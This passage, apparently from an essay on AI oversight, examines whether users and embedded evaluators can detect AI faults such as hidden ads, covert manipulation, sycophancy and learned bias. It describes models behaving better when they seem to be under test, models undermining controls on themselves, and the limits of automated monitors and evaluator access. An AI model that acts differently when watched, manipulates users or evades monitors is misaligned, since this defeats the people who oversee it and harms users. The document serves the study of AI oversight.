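People also have trouble noticing advertisements in a chatbot's answers. In 2024, Tang and others gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, labeled ads, or unlabeled ads in its answers. Participants struggled to detect the ads and gave better ratings to answers with unlabeled ones. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive. A company that looked only at the ratings would conclude that its customers liked hidden advertising, a mistake similar to one OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

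A chatbot with a hidden aim can also steer decisions. In a 2025 experiment by Sabour and others, 233 people discussed either a financial choice or an emotional problem with a chatbot. In the financial conversations, about 62% of those with a secretly manipulative chatbot shifted toward a harmful option, compared with 36% of those with a neutral one. In the emotional conversations, the figures were 42% and 13%. The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own savings.

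A biased AI can influence people's decisions even after they stop using it. Matute, who removed the failure light from the noise experiments, later worked with Vicente on a simulated medical task. Participants classified tissue samples, and some participants had help from an AI that consistently misclassified certain samples. They tended to make the same errors as the AI, and kept making them after they lost its help. An experienced doctor might resist this influence better than someone learning an invented diagnosis. But if an employer trains new staff alongside a biased system and later asks them to review its decisions, they may agree with it because they have learned its errors.

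Low detection rates matter less when a fault reaches many people. If a biased assistant serves 100 people and each has only a 5% chance of noticing, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. But some people also suspect a bias where none exists. If each of 100 users has a 4% chance of complaining about a fair assistant, there is a 98% chance of at least one complaint. The company would receive complaints about both assistants, and would learn almost nothing from getting five instead of four. It also needs to know how many people would "notice" a bias that wasn't there, which experiments leave out when they report only how many noticed a real one.

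### From platforms to AI

The evidence about drivers and creators suggests a worry about AI systems in general. It can be stated as an argument with three premises:

1. Systems that are opaque, keep changing and don't answer to the people subject to them lead those people to form false beliefs about causes or to stop testing.
2. AI systems will stand in this relation to many people.
3. Catching misaligned behavior depends partly on those people.

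If all three premises are true, some misaligned behavior will continue because the people best placed to notice it have blamed something else or given up. Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion applies much more to some people than to others.

### Do opaque systems mislead people?

The evidence for false beliefs is strongest when people judge from their own experience. Students without a failure light thought they were stopping a noise, and someone who offers a chatbot a tip may credit the tip for the next good answer. People also give up on useful actions that are rarely rewarded.

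When people pool their evidence, they often find a real effect. The British drivers were right about Uber's share of many fares, and Claude Code's users were right that it had got worse. These cases are evidence that people can learn about an opaque system they are under, but both were prominent complaints, so they don't show how often groups are wrong.

Pooling results can also solve the problem of small samples. One developer would need thousands of tasks to detect a drop as small as the one from Claude Code's word limit, but 380 developers could detect it if each ran ten tasks before the change and ten after. They would have to report every result, not just the failures, so a shared set of tests would work better for this than a forum.

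People can report an effect without understanding its cause. The users who complained about ChatGPT's overfamiliar tone didn't know about the reward for Nerdy answers, but OpenAI found the goblins while following up their complaint. Beliefs that lead people to blame themselves hinder detection most. A streamer who thinks she failed because she didn't work hard enough sees nothing to report, and neither does a chatbot user who blames every bad answer on her own prompt.

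A fall in reports of misbehavior, like a fall in appeals, could mean that the system is behaving better or that people have given up on complaining.

### Can people test an AI system?

Someone chatting with an AI has options that a courier lacks. She can ask it to explain its answer, ask again in a new conversation, or ask a rival company's model. A developer can give two coding agents the same task and compare the results.

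A user who suspects a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain, repeat the question, or ask another company's model, but each check has a weakness. The explanation comes from the same system that gave the suspicious answer. Repeating the question exposes errors that come and go, but not a steady bias. If a chatbot always recommends the same brand of camera, the user may take its consistency as confirmation. Another company's model is a better check, unless both models learned the same bias from similar data. The user also has to suspect something before trying any of these checks, and many of the participants in the hidden-influence experiments didn't.

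A job applicant rejected by an AI system can't do most of these things. The employer chose the system and sees its scores, while the applicant may see only a rejection letter. She can't resubmit her application with one detail changed to find out what mattered. She can apply elsewhere, but other employers may use the same system. Workers whose schedules or pay depend on an AI are in a similar position, though some have a legal right to an explanation. The worry about platforms therefore applies best to people subject to an AI that somebody else chose.

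Even someone who can test a system may not see how it treats others, because some models behave differently when they appear to be under test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have to allow for this *evaluation awareness*. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found posts in which a model mistook an ordinary conversation for a test and adjusted its answers.

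Ordinary users are more valuable as witnesses when an AI system behaves better on tasks that look like tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.01% of tasks that look like tests, an evaluator who runs 1,000 recognizable tests has about a 10% chance of seeing any misbehavior. The model would misbehave in about ten of 1,000 real tasks, although the people involved might not recognize it. A system that adapts to each person could also behave well with a user who checks its work and badly with one who doesn't, in which case the first user would honestly tell the second that nothing was wrong.

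### Can professionals do the noticing?

It would matter less whether ordinary people noticed an AI system acting against them if professional evaluators and automated monitors caught everything important. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators much closer access than before.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organization that studies scheming by AI models, argues that this is too late because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo also says the danger depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. It adds that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the problem behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because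 the problem arose much earlier in development.

On October 15, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

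The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

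That disclosure makes the arrangement considerably more trustworthy because readers at least know where the gaps are, though they still have to take METR's word for what is missing. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives other experts more reason to want to see it.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that will work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, and check whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests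 for behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics said this was much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, when he also spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

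The rule about employees matters because informal remarks are often the first sign of a fault. OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off when the measurements looked fine. An outsider who had seen only the measurements would have approved the update too. Employees may keep a vague doubt to themselves if they have to be on a list or if their employer will hear about the conversation. Apollo has the right to explain publicly how its access limited its work, so it can report this if it happens.

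Embedded evaluators can find misconduct that no customer could, such as a model undermining its own training. Detecting it doesn't depend on ordinary people, who can't report on a model that only the company's employees have used.

In ordinary use, by contrast, users and employees prompted the investigations into flattery, goblins and the decline of Claude Code, after the companies' tests had missed the problems or failed to prevent them. Transluce's review might have caught the flattery in advance, because an outsider reading OpenAI's list of tests in early 2025 could have asked why none of them measured sycophancy. A reviewer would have been less likely to think of asking for a test for goblins.

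Automated monitors have a similar limit. They can read far more conversations than people can, but they have to be told what to look for. Counting uses of "goblin" across ChatGPT was easy once a researcher had suggested the word. In the Centre's collection, users notice the incidents first, and an AI model then sorts through their posts. A company could combine the two approaches by searching its records when users make a vague complaint, as OpenAI did when people called GPT-5.1 overfamiliar.

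Neither company's arrangement helps the rejected applicant much. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can examine the model, but the employer decides what instructions to give it, which documents it reads and what score is good enough. If those choices are at fault, the evidence is in the employer's records, which the applicant can't see and the evaluator would normally have no reason to request.
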